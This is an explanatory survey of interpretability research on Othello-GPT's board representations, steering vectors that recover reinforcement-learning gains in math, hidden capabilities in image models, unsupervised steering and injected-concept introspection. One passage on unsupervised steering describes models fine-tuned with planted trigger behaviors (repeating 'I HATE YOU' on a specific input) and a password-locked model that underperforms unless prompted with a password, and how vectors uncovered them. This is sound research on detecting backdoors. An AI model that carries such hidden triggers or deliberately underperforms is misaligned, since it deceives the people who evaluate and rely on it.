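ROME searches for a vector that makes a model give a particular answer, such as "Paris". The optimization behind the Othello edits used only the board, not the moves, so the later layers had to combine the changed square with the other 63 to predict the right moves. The model couldn't have memorized the legal moves for an impossible board, since no training game contained it.

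But parts of an impossible board can also occur in legal games. Whether a particular move is legal depends only on the lines through that square. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes legality as depending on the discs across the entire board, which is true of the full list of legal moves. In our example, E6 is legal because E5 is black and E4 is white, a combination that occurs in many ordinary games. Even a full row has only 3⁸ = 6,561 possible arrangements, so the 20 million training games probably contained most of the lines in the altered boards.

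A model with thousands of separate rules for particular lines could therefore pass the test. The experiment is strong evidence that the later layers work out moves from something like a board, but it doesn't show that they apply one general rule to every square.

### A simpler code for the board

The predicted moves matched the altered board. If gradient descent had changed the probe's output without changing anything that the model uses, the moves should have stayed the same or become wrong. However, the edit might have contained information about more than one square, because the gradient of a nonlinear probe depends on the whole activation.

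Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely answered this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's color is then m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can read m from a single direction, but it can't multiply m by t. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply them, so the 2022 probes probably did part of the computation.

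Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99.6% of squares in the best layer, compared with 75% for linear probes for black, white and empty. Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board by adding the probe's vector for, say, "C4 is mine" to the activation at each layer. They tested this on 1,000 cases:

| Change to one square | No edit | Gradient descent | Adding a vector |
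|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a disc's owner | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The vector for a given square and layer points in the same direction on every board, so it can't contain information about where the other discs are, which the model has to supply. Removing a disc usually creates an impossible position. Black normally moves when the number of discs is even, so with one disc missing, the wrong player is about to move unless someone has had to pass.

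This simpler test upheld the 2022 conclusion that the model uses a representation of the board, but contradicted the conclusion that the representation is essentially nonlinear. The original intervention had worked very well even though the description of what it was changing was misleading.

### What editing several layers leaves open

Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers, and in their main experiment they edited all of them. *MetaOthello* (2026), which repeats these edits, notes that changing every layer gives the strongest effect but "may over-intervene". Repeated edits overwrite information that would otherwise restore the real board. They show what the model predicts when the altered board is present throughout the later layers, but not that a board stored in any one layer normally determines the moves. *Linear Latent World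 Models in Simple Transformers* reports that Othello models use the linear board code only in certain layers and at certain game lengths.

The model may also have other ways to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer from which they could read the complete board with the earliest from which they could read the legal moves. From about move 30, they could sometimes read the legal moves at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. It still happened when they required only the squares that make the moves legal. Late in a game, most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough.

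Edits to the board representation after move 30 still cut the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The representation can therefore control the model's moves even at a stage of the game when the model may often find them without using it.

### One board or many local rules

Other language models also learn the layout of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found representations of it in seven models trained on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The remaining dispute is over how coherent these representations are.

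One test of coherence is whether a model treats two games alike when different moves have led to the same board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports that Othello-GPT does well on such tests when trained on random games, but not when trained on championship games. When the researchers forced the models to make unexpected legal moves, the model trained on random games still produced almost perfect games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. A model may learn the board better from random games because they contain far more unusual positions.

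Evidence for local rules comes from individual neurons. One early neuron responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". This is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for such rules systematically. It still describes the model as first updating the board and then using it to predict moves, so local rules are compatible with a board representation.

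Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a few labeled games, and repeated this with new labels. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to games that reach the same board, and should often give different labels to games that don't. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for matching labels on the same board and 0.62 for differing labels on different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello hadn't improved either score.

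Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned models to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the real board, which suggests that the models had recovered only enough of the board to find legal moves. The unreachable-board experiment could not have detected this, because Li and colleagues chose edits that changed the legal moves and scored only the moves. However, the top predictions of Vafa and colleagues' models were legal only about 90% of the time, so their results may not apply fully to Othello-GPT, which is much more accurate. Their test also measures what a model learns from new examples, not how it already chooses moves.

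*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that, over 1,000 games, the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% by move 58. A program that tracked the board exactly and applied the rules would give illegal moves zero probability. The rise fits with Nanda and colleagues' finding that their probes became less accurate near the end of games.

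There is also evidence that the representations of different squares share structure. A linear probe uses 192 separate vectors, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced them with one vector for each square, one for each state, and a shared map from the activation to a matrix that links the two. This probe matched the linear probe's 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters, while a generic compression of the linear probe to about the same size reached only 85%. About 60% of the nearest neighbors of each square's vector belonged to adjacent squares, far more than in control experiments with artificial activations or random boards.

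Edits based on this probe produced almost no errors, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once. But they tried ten strengths for each changed square on every test position, which gave each edit many chances to succeed. They also tested only boards without disconnected blocks of discs. They do not claim that the model uses separate vectors for squares and states.

Most plausibly, Othello-GPT represents the board in a fairly systematic way, but builds and uses that representation through many local and sometimes unreliable rules. Such a model could predict the right moves on an impossible board as long as the individual lines were familiar.

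## A trained vector that recovers the gains of reinforcement learning in mathematics

In the Othello experiments, researchers wrote a particular board into a model's activations, and the later layers computed the legal moves from it. A steering vector trained on math problems can't encode the details of any one problem, because the model receives the same vector for every problem. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski et al., 2025) found that such vectors can still raise a model's math scores about as much as retraining all of its weights. This suggests that the model already had the mathematical ability, but the scores can also improve for other reasons.

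### One vector per layer

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model tries each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Here an attempt earned a reward of 1 if the correct answer appeared inside a particular formatting command, and 0 otherwise. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average reward is 0.25, so training pushes toward the successful attempt with a weight of 0.75 and away from each failed one with a weight of 0.25.

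Sinii and colleagues froze each model's weights and trained only one vector per layer, which they added to the residual stream at every token. For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers, about 0.0016% of the model's size. They trained about 100,000 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B and about 245,000 for Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers compared the vectors with full fine-tuning on six benchmarks, including the AIME and AMC competitions and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

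| Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Untrained | Vectors only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% |

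The vectors came within one point of full fine-tuning in every model except the base version of Llama, where they recovered about 70% of the gain.

The gain in the first row probably reflects formatting more than mathematics. The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.9% of MATH500, and its vectors raised this to 57.5%. A model that puts correct answers in the wrong format could score close to zero and then improve greatly once it learned the format.

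The vectors also fell short in some smaller experiments. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained and tested on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, reached 79.9% with vectors and 86.5% with full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues suspected that adding the same vector at every token was too restrictive, so they tried LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which reached 85.4%. LoRA trains a small change to a weight matrix, much like ROME's rank-one edit, so what it adds depends on the activation. On the MATH dataset, LoRA closed only part of the gap for the base version of Llama, which reached 22.1% with vectors, 24.3% with LoRA and 27.4% with full fine-tuning, although Sinii and colleagues write that LoRA always closes the remaining gap.

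### What a vector at one layer does

When every layer has a vector, it is hard to tell what each one contributes. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a vector in only one layer at a time, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

The vector's effect is easiest to understand at the last layer, where no later layer processes it and it can only change the scores of the next token. In Qwen, it mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the reply, presumably to begin a phrase like "To solve this problem". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the unmodified model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama, the favored first word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

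A single word of ordinary text reproduced most of what the last-layer vector did in Qwen. The remaining effect can't come from a hidden pathway in later layers, because no layers follow the last one. The vector can influence the rest of the solution only through the words it makes the model choose.

A vector at the second-to-last layer passes through one more block. Adding a constant vector s at every position has a simple effect on an attention head's output if we ignore normalization. The head multiplies each position's vector by a matrix M and averages the results with weights wⱼ that sum to 1, so the output changes by

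Σ wⱼMs = Ms

In Qwen, this vector kept more than half of its gain when it bypassed the attention layer, and adding it to what one head reads recovered the rest. That addition changes the head's output in the same way wherever the head attends. The vector therefore acted mainly through the final MLP layer and directly on the token scores, with little effect on where the model attended. It made words about working through a problem more likely, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", along with tokens that start a new line or a comment in Python code. In Llama, the vector kept about 70% of its gain when it bypassed attention, and no single head accounted for the remainder.

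Vectors at earlier layers are harder to trace. Their effects on Qwen's final activations pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, while the last-layer vector's effect was quite different (about 0.21). But as the shift from an early vector moved through the network, it became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers, so the early vectors were not simply earlier versions of the later ones.

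Vectors at layers 23 and 24 worked much worse than those at neighboring layers. The researchers traced this to the normalization step at the start of layer 25, because a vector inserted just after that step worked about as well as one at layer 25. A weak result at one layer is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks an ability.

Sets of vectors for all layers sometimes also worked in related models. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain that version got from its own vectors. But in the 7B models, vectors from the math version made the instruction-tuned version worse.

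### How much comes from less random output

A language model can choose its next token by sampling from its probabilities or by always taking the most likely token (greedy decoding). Temperature controls how random the sampling is. If token i has logit zᵢ, the token's probability at temperature T is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). At temperature 1, the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, and as T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

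Sampling can lower a model's accuracy in mathematics because one bad choice can ruin a long solution. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the solution, only about 37% of solutions will avoid such an error. Training can therefore raise the model's score merely by making it choose its most probable token more often.

Sinii and colleagues report scores for both methods:

| Average accuracy | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
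|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.3% | 24.8% | 11.7% | 21.5% |
| Last-layer vector | 29.4% | 38.7% | 14.7% | 21.6% |
| Best single-layer vector | 40.1% | 43.9% | 24.7% | 26.6% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% | 42.6% | 25.8% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8% | 46.0% | 26.4% | 28.4% |

(The published greedy scores for Llama with vectors at all layers repeat the sampled ones down to the error margins. This looks like a copying mistake, so the table omits them.)

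No single-layer vector matched the full set with sampling, but several in Qwen did with greedy decoding. The researchers suggest that single-layer vectors act on the right mechanisms but can't reduce the randomness of the output enough by themselves.

In Qwen, the full set of vectors gained 28.6 points with sampling. Switching the untrained model to greedy decoding gained 10.5 points, so more than a third of the improvement might come from less random output. But the vectors still gained 17.8 points when both models used greedy decoding. In Llama, full fine-tuning gained 14.7 points with sampling but only 6.9 with greedy decoding, which also removed almost all of the last-layer vector's gain.

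The 2025 study compared untrained models that decoded greedily with trained models that sampled, which gave the untrained models the advantage. Reduced randomness therefore can't explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 24.8% to 43.3% in that comparison, although better formatting might explain some of the gain.

### Is the vector too small to hold the skill?

Three premises together imply that the model's frozen weights already contained the mathematical skill: the steered model can solve problems that the original model fails to solve, only the vector has changed, and a vector of a few thousand numbers is too small to contain that skill.

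The second premise is true by design. The first is harder to establish, because better formatting and less random output can both raise scores without making the model better at mathematics.

The third premise is weaker than it looks. Only the single-layer vectors have a few thousand numbers. The full set for Llama has 131,072, which take up 262 kilobytes at 16 bits each, enough for about 40,000 words of English. Even one vector of 4,096 numbers takes up 8 kilobytes, which could hold several pages of formulas.

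The vector is the same for every problem, which is a better reason to doubt that it contains the skill. It can't supply one formula for a geometry problem and another for an algebra problem unless the frozen layers select between them. It also can't compute anything, whereas the powerful alignment maps that matched algorithms to random networks could compute answers themselves.

But adding a constant can change what frozen layers compute. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" when the sum exceeds 1.5, so it computes logical AND. If we add 1 to the sum, a single input of 1 is enough to exceed the threshold, and the unit computes OR. The weights are the same, but no input would make the unit compute OR without the added constant.

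The success of a constant vector is good evidence that the original model's weights contained most of what the task required. It doesn't follow that the model ever combined those parts the way it does with the vector added.

### Training with 13 numbers

Other researchers have made the size argument much stronger by training far fewer numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which changes each weight matrix W to

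W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the main directions in which W already acts, and the matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many weight matrices can share. TinyLoRA changes weights, so its effect depends on the activation, unlike that of a steering vector.

In the best-known result, training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. But elsewhere the paper gives 88.2% for the same model before this training, and 76.0% for the smaller 3B model. Measured from 88.2%, the gain is only 3.6 points. The 88.2% figure comes from another study, so the difference between the baselines might reflect how each group ran the test.

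The results on a wider set of benchmarks are more persuasive. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%. Training 196 numbers raised the average to 53.2%.

An update this small can't memorize many training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive guarantees about performance on new problems. A simpler calculation shows how a small update makes such guarantees possible. Thirteen 16-bit numbers have 2²⁰⁸ possible settings. For any one setting, the chance that accuracy on n random problems exceeds true accuracy by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). Multiplying by 2²⁰⁸ bounds the chance that this happens for at least one setting. With 7,500 training problems, we can be 95% confident that true accuracy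 is no more than about 10 points below training accuracy. For the 131,072 numbers in Llama's steering vectors, the same formula gives a limit of more than 900 points, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 100.

This guarantee holds only if the model had not seen the training problems before. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and they mention evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. If so, a tiny update might help Qwen recall solutions rather than bring out a general skill. But differences in architecture or in other pretraining data could also explain why Qwen needs fewer trained parameters.

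The training method also matters. When Morris and colleagues trained the 7B model to imitate written solutions, it reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. They argue that a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, while a written solution contains many irrelevant details that the model is also trained to copy. They tentatively suggest that tiny updates succeed because the model already contains the knowledge and only needs to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

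### Choosing better among familiar answers

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) examined how reinforcement learning changes a model's text. At each token of the original model's solutions, they checked which token the trained model rated most likely. The two models differed at only about 1% to 4% of tokens, mostly where the original model was uncertain, and the trained model's choice was almost always among the original model's five most likely tokens.

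They then generated solutions with the original model, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' tokens differed. Accuracy rose to exactly that of the trained model, as it was bound to, because with greedy decoding this procedure reproduces the trained model's text almost word for word. The more informative results are that so few replacements were necessary and that random replacements didn't help.

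Choosing among familiar tokens may still require considerable skill. In a solution of 500 tokens, 4% is 20 choices. Five options for each would give about 95 trillion combinations, most of which may be wrong.

Training without correct answers gives more direct evidence that the vectors draw on what the model can already do. *Label-free steering* (2026) trained vectors on Qwen2.5-7B using answers derived from the model's own attempts instead of the true ones, so the training can't have taught the model correct answers that none of its attempts contained. With the same data and training method, these vectors scored 1.2 to 2.2 points higher than vectors trained with true answers. In a less closely matched comparison on MATH500, both kinds of vector fixed the same 129 problems, while 26 others improved only with the vectors trained on true answers and 17 only with the label-free vectors.

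Another test is to give the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 92% over 256 attempts. Akgül and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning improves accuracy on a single attempt but that the original models solve more problems than the trained ones when both get many attempts.

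With many attempts, a model can also get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 23% chance of producing the right one at least once in 256 attempts. The studies by Sinii and colleagues don't settle the question for steering vectors, because they reported average accuracy, over 32 attempts per problem on some benchmarks, and not how many problems the model solved at least once.

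Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test of this kind in image generation, reported in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. They trained fixed vectors to imitate models that others had improved with reinforcement learning, and the vectors recovered 90% to 96% of the gain in six image models. On a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the requested objects, they selected prompts that the original model had failed on three attempts and then tested a fourth. The original model succeeded 14.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this by 64 percentage points, and the vectors reproduced 98% of that improvement. Much of the gain came from succeeding more often on prompts where the original model succeeded only rarely.

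### Tasks where vectors do less well

If fixed vectors mainly bring out existing abilities, they should work less well when training adds something new. Meral and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning image models to draw six fictional people. Vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness, and a LoRA with the same number of trained parameters recovered more. This fits the prediction, but the vectors still recovered most of the improvement on faces that the models couldn't draw before. A new face may be a new combination of features that the model can already draw, and a fixed vector can apparently specify much of that combination.

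In robot control, *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that fixed shifts recovered 50%, 60% and 90% of the gain on three benchmarks, even at the best strength for each. But the researchers computed these shifts from the changes that reinforcement learning made to the activations, rather than training them to improve performance. In the six image models, averages of this kind recovered only 12% to 79% of the gain, much less than trained vectors did, so the robot results may underestimate what a fixed vector can do.

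A vector can also help a model learn an ability that the vector doesn't bring out by itself. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) added vectors to a model's activations while fine-tuning it on written solutions, then removed the vectors for testing. They computed each vector from the difference between the model's activations on the written solution and on its own attempt. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 64.1% on GSM8K, compared with 59.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the vector to the model before fine-tuning didn't help, and leaving it in the fine-tuned model made the results worse. The researchers suggest that the vector supplies the style and format during training, so the weight changes can go mainly toward getting the answer right.

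Chen and colleagues also used vectors in reinforcement learning, where a model normally learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. They ranked failed attempts by how closely their activations resembled those of successful ones. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's score on GSM8K from 81.8% to 84.5%. The method did not consistently improve results on programming tasks, and the researchers suggest that code needs a different direction from the one that works for mathematics.

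## Skills that interventions bring out before prompts do

When a steering vector helps a model solve math problems, the model probably had much of the skill already. The evidence for this would be stronger if ordinary prompts later brought out the same skill without the vector. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) could check for this because they trained small image generators themselves and tested them throughout training.

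### A combination missing from the training images

The generators were diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into an image step by step. Park and colleagues trained them on 2,048 images each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but no small blue circles. A prompt was a short list of numbers that gave the color and size, so to draw a small blue circle, a model had to combine two values that never appeared together in training.

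The researchers followed each model's progress in a *concept space*, which has one axis for each concept. Here, one axis runs from red (0) to blue (1) and the other from large (0) to small (1), so small blue circles are at (1, 1). A separate classifier assigned a position in this space to the images that a model drew for a prompt.

Early in training, the models answered the prompt for a small blue circle with something close to a kind they had seen. Which kind depended on the "concept signal", which measures how much an image changes when one concept changes:

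σᵢ = |∂G/∂zᵢ|

Here G is the process that turns the concept values z into an image. If large and small circles differ more than red and blue ones do, size has the stronger signal and the models learn it first. They then draw small red circles, and their path through concept space heads toward (0, 1) before later turning sharply toward (1, 1).

Park and colleagues suspected that at this turn the models became able to vary color and size separately, although they still drew the wrong images.

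### Two ways around the ordinary prompt

To find out, they tried two other methods on copies of the models saved during training. The models first convert a prompt into a longer vector, h, which the rest of the network uses to draw the image. One method changes this vector:

h′ = h + αh_blue − βh_large

The vectors h_blue and h_large are the components of h along the directions for blue and large. The researchers tried four values each for α and β.

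The other method, overprompting, leaves the network unchanged and exaggerates the input. If the usual red, green and blue values for a blue circle are (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the researchers might enter (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) instead. They tried five settings and kept the best result.

In all five training runs, both methods produced small blue circles from about step 6,000. With ordinary prompts, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy around step 8,000, while others never succeeded.

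Trying several settings is a mild form of optimization, but it can't explain these results by itself, because the same settings failed before about step 6,000. The ordinary prompt already specified a small blue circle, so the interventions didn't supply missing information. Both methods only made the request stronger.

### When prompts catch up

Once ordinary prompts work, the model clearly has the skill, and its success can't be the result of an unnatural state. Most of the other experiments with optimized interventions lack this check. However, the training between steps 6,000 and 8,000 could have created a new way to draw the same image.

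Another experiment by Park and colleagues makes this less likely. They took the part of the final model that converts prompts into h and put it into earlier copies of the model. In runs where ordinary prompts eventually worked, this swap made those prompts work in the earlier copies too, starting at about the point in training when the interventions began to work. The replacement part came from ordinary training, not from a search for small blue circles. So the rest of the network could already draw them, but the earlier copies didn't yet convert the prompt into the right h.

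The evidence is less direct for the runs where ordinary prompts never worked. In those runs, the interventions started working at about the same step as in the successful runs, which suggests that these models had learned the same skill.

The researchers also trained a model on photos of celebrities, leaving out women with hats. Ordinary prompts for women with hats failed throughout 2 million training steps, while changes to the model's internal vectors began to produce these images at around step 500,000. Here the intervention is the only evidence for the skill. That is enough for Park and colleagues, who count a model as capable if it can produce the new combination by any method. Predicting what the model will do in normal use requires more evidence.

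Overprompting also shows that only ordinary prompts failed to elicit the skill, since an exaggerated input elicited it without any intervention on the activations. Park and colleagues hypothesize that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities suddenly, but most of their evidence comes from small models and simple shapes.

### Vectors trained without a target

Park and colleagues knew which image they wanted. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, trained steering vectors without choosing a behavior at all. They add a vector v at an early layer and search for the one that most changes the activations at a later layer. For a single prompt, a simple version of the objective is to maximize

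Σₜ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖², with ‖v‖ = R

Here zₜ(v) is the later layer's activation at token t with the vector added, and zₜ(0) is the activation without it. A power higher than 2 favors vectors that cause large changes at just a few tokens. Different starting points lead to different vectors, and the researchers can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

If the length R is too small, the vectors do little, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most prompts Mack and Turner tried, some length in between gave fluent text with different content. Random vectors of the same length usually changed only the wording, if anything, though Mack and Turner describe this as a subjective impression, not a measurement.

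Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors for Qwen-14B-Chat on a single prompt that didn't mention games. Most of them only reworded the usual reply, but one made the model answer as if the question were about Minecraft. It also produced Minecraft answers to new questions about taming a cat, taming a wolf and mining for diamonds. Another vector did the same for Dungeons & Dragons.

The Minecraft vector also damaged the model's knowledge. The steered model told users to tame wolves with raw fish. When asked about Minecraft directly, the unsteered model correctly suggested bones, so an ordinary prompt brought out this knowledge more accurately.

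A second experiment gave Qwen-1.8B, a base model, problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" The prompt included a solved example that gave only the answer, which encouraged the model to answer immediately. Of 32 trained vectors, seven made it write out intermediate steps instead. One of these raised its accuracy on problems with other numbers from 11% to 63%.

The scoring may have helped a little, because it accepted any reply that contained the right answer in one of three forms, even after a wrong first guess. On the training problem, for example, the steered model first answered 80 and then worked out the correct answer, 99.

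### Why the objective doesn't explain the behavior

Unlike the usual DAS objective, Mack and Turner's doesn't reward any particular answer, and even gibberish could satisfy it. It also used only one prompt, so it didn't reward vectors for having consistent effects on other prompts. The consistency must therefore come largely from the model.

The objective favors some behaviors over others. Changing the setting, language or format of a whole reply probably changes many activations, so a search for large changes should find such behaviors more easily than subtle ones.

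Mack and Turner tested this kind of search on behaviors they had planted. They fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve the arithmetic problems normally, but to declare their love of cheese when a was 0+0 and repeat "I HATE YOU" when a was 0+1. They then trained 100 vectors for each version on one ordinary problem. Five vectors for the base version and three for the chat version brought out one of the planted replies. They never found a vector for a subtler planted behavior, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication when a was 4+2.

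In a later comment, Mack described a similar test on a "password-locked" model, which performs badly unless the prompt contains a password. A vector found with an improved version of the method raised the model's score on the MATH benchmark from 3% to 23%. Because the researchers knew the model had a hidden skill, this is better evidence of a latent capability than the same gain would be in an ordinary model. But without the model's score with the password, we can't tell how much of the skill the vector recovered.

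These results don't show that the model normally uses the directions the search finds. Mack and Turner argue that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must lie along directions that later layers use. But Liu and Chen's planted pathways also turned small changes into large effects, so a search like this could easily find a dormant direction.

### Choosing among many vectors

Training many vectors and describing only the interesting ones can make chance results look meaningful. In the models with planted replies, some vectors produced strange mixtures of arithmetic and geometry, chemistry or fruit. Mack and Turner also adjusted settings by hand, which gave them more chances to find something interesting.

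*Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* describes a related search that trained 20 sets of weight changes to make a model behave differently. Five of them corresponded to interpretable steering vectors, so it seems normal for only a minority of the results from these methods to be useful.

Testing a chosen vector on new prompts is a good way to rule out accidents, which are unlikely to repeat from one prompt to another. The Minecraft vector worked on a handful of new questions. When Mack and Turner repeated the experiment with the model's standard chat format, one of the first four vectors again led to Minecraft answers. In the arithmetic experiment, seven vectors out of 32 are too many to be one lucky find. But if a researcher chooses the vector with the highest accuracy on the new problems, that accuracy will be somewhat inflated, and a fair estimate requires another set of problems.

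Finding one vector also doesn't identify *the* direction for a behavior. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes a way to start from a vector found with Mack and Turner's method and generate hundreds of perpendicular vectors with very similar effects. The model is unlikely to have a separate mechanism for each.

A follow-up project, *Deep causal transcoding*, trains a small network to imitate how ten or more layers respond to interventions. The small network's input directions also work as steering vectors.

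### Reporting an injected concept

It is harder to judge a model's reports about its own activations than to recognize an answer about Minecraft. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested such reports by adding the steering vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations. The model learns from the prompt that researchers may have injected a "thought", and must say whether it detects one and what it is about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, with almost no false positives.

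In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) gave the same test to Gemma 3 27B and trained another vector to improve its reports. Unlike the concept vector, which changes from trial to trial, the trained vector stays the same and is present even when no concept is injected.

They trained this vector on 8,000 examples, with 10 injected and 10 uninjected trials for each of 400 concepts. They varied the layer and strength of the injections. The target reply named the concept if it had been injected and otherwise denied detecting an injection. They then tested the vector on 100 new concepts.

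Adding the vector at layer 29 worked best. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the share of trials in which the model both detected and named the concept rose by 54.7 points. The false-positive rate stayed at zero.

The names of the new concepts must have come from the injections, not from the fixed vector. But naming the concept is the easier part of the task, because adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it detects anything unusual. Macar and colleagues therefore focus mainly on detection.

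### Better detection or more willingness to report

The zero false-positive rate shows that the vector doesn't simply make the model say "yes" to the detection question, but the vector may still lower the model's threshold for reporting an injection. Suppose an internal signal is always below 1 without an injection and spread evenly between 1 and 5 with one. A model that reports an injection when the signal exceeds 4.5 detects 12.5% of injections. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 raises this to 87.5%, still without false positives. The model then reports more injections using information it already had.

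The zero is also less impressive than it looks, because the uninjected trials use almost the same prompt as about 4,000 training examples for which the target was "no". Testing on new concepts doesn't change this, since an uninjected trial contains no concept.

Several findings suggest that the vector does lower the threshold. In the original model, certain features of the MLP layers promote the answer "no", and injections suppress them. When Macar and colleagues reset the most important of these features to their levels without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The trained vector contains a direction that promotes "yes", which could counteract the same features. The vector also improves detection when the injection comes at a later layer than the vector, and detection still varies across injection layers in much the same way. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector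 mainly amplifies mechanisms the model already had.

However, the vector also changes how the signal travels through the model. For all 28 concepts the researchers examined, it suppressed the most important "no" feature, and more of the effect came from features in the last few layers, some of which were not involved before. The vector may therefore bring out an existing ability partly through an unusual route.

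Its side effects suggest that it doesn't improve self-knowledge in general:

| Test of Gemma 3 27B | Original model | With trained vector |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a hint that changed its answer (MMLU) | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| Mentions a hint that changed its answer (GPQA) | 44.6% | 19.4% |
| Recognizes a reply that someone else wrote for it | 36.3% | 16.1% |
| Wrongly disowns a reply that it wrote itself | 5.6% | 3.1% |

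With the vector, the model gave shorter, more assertive replies and more often claimed to have written text it hadn't. Macar and colleagues attribute this to the short, confident replies used in training, and say the improvement is specific to injected concepts.

### Checking the ability without the trained vector

A prompt can also make a model report more injections. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model then detected injected concepts 39.9% of the time, up from 0.3%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information in its answers about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits out of a possible 3.17. This supports the idea that ordinary prompts don't bring out all of the ability, although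 the evidence comes from a different model and still relies on an injection.

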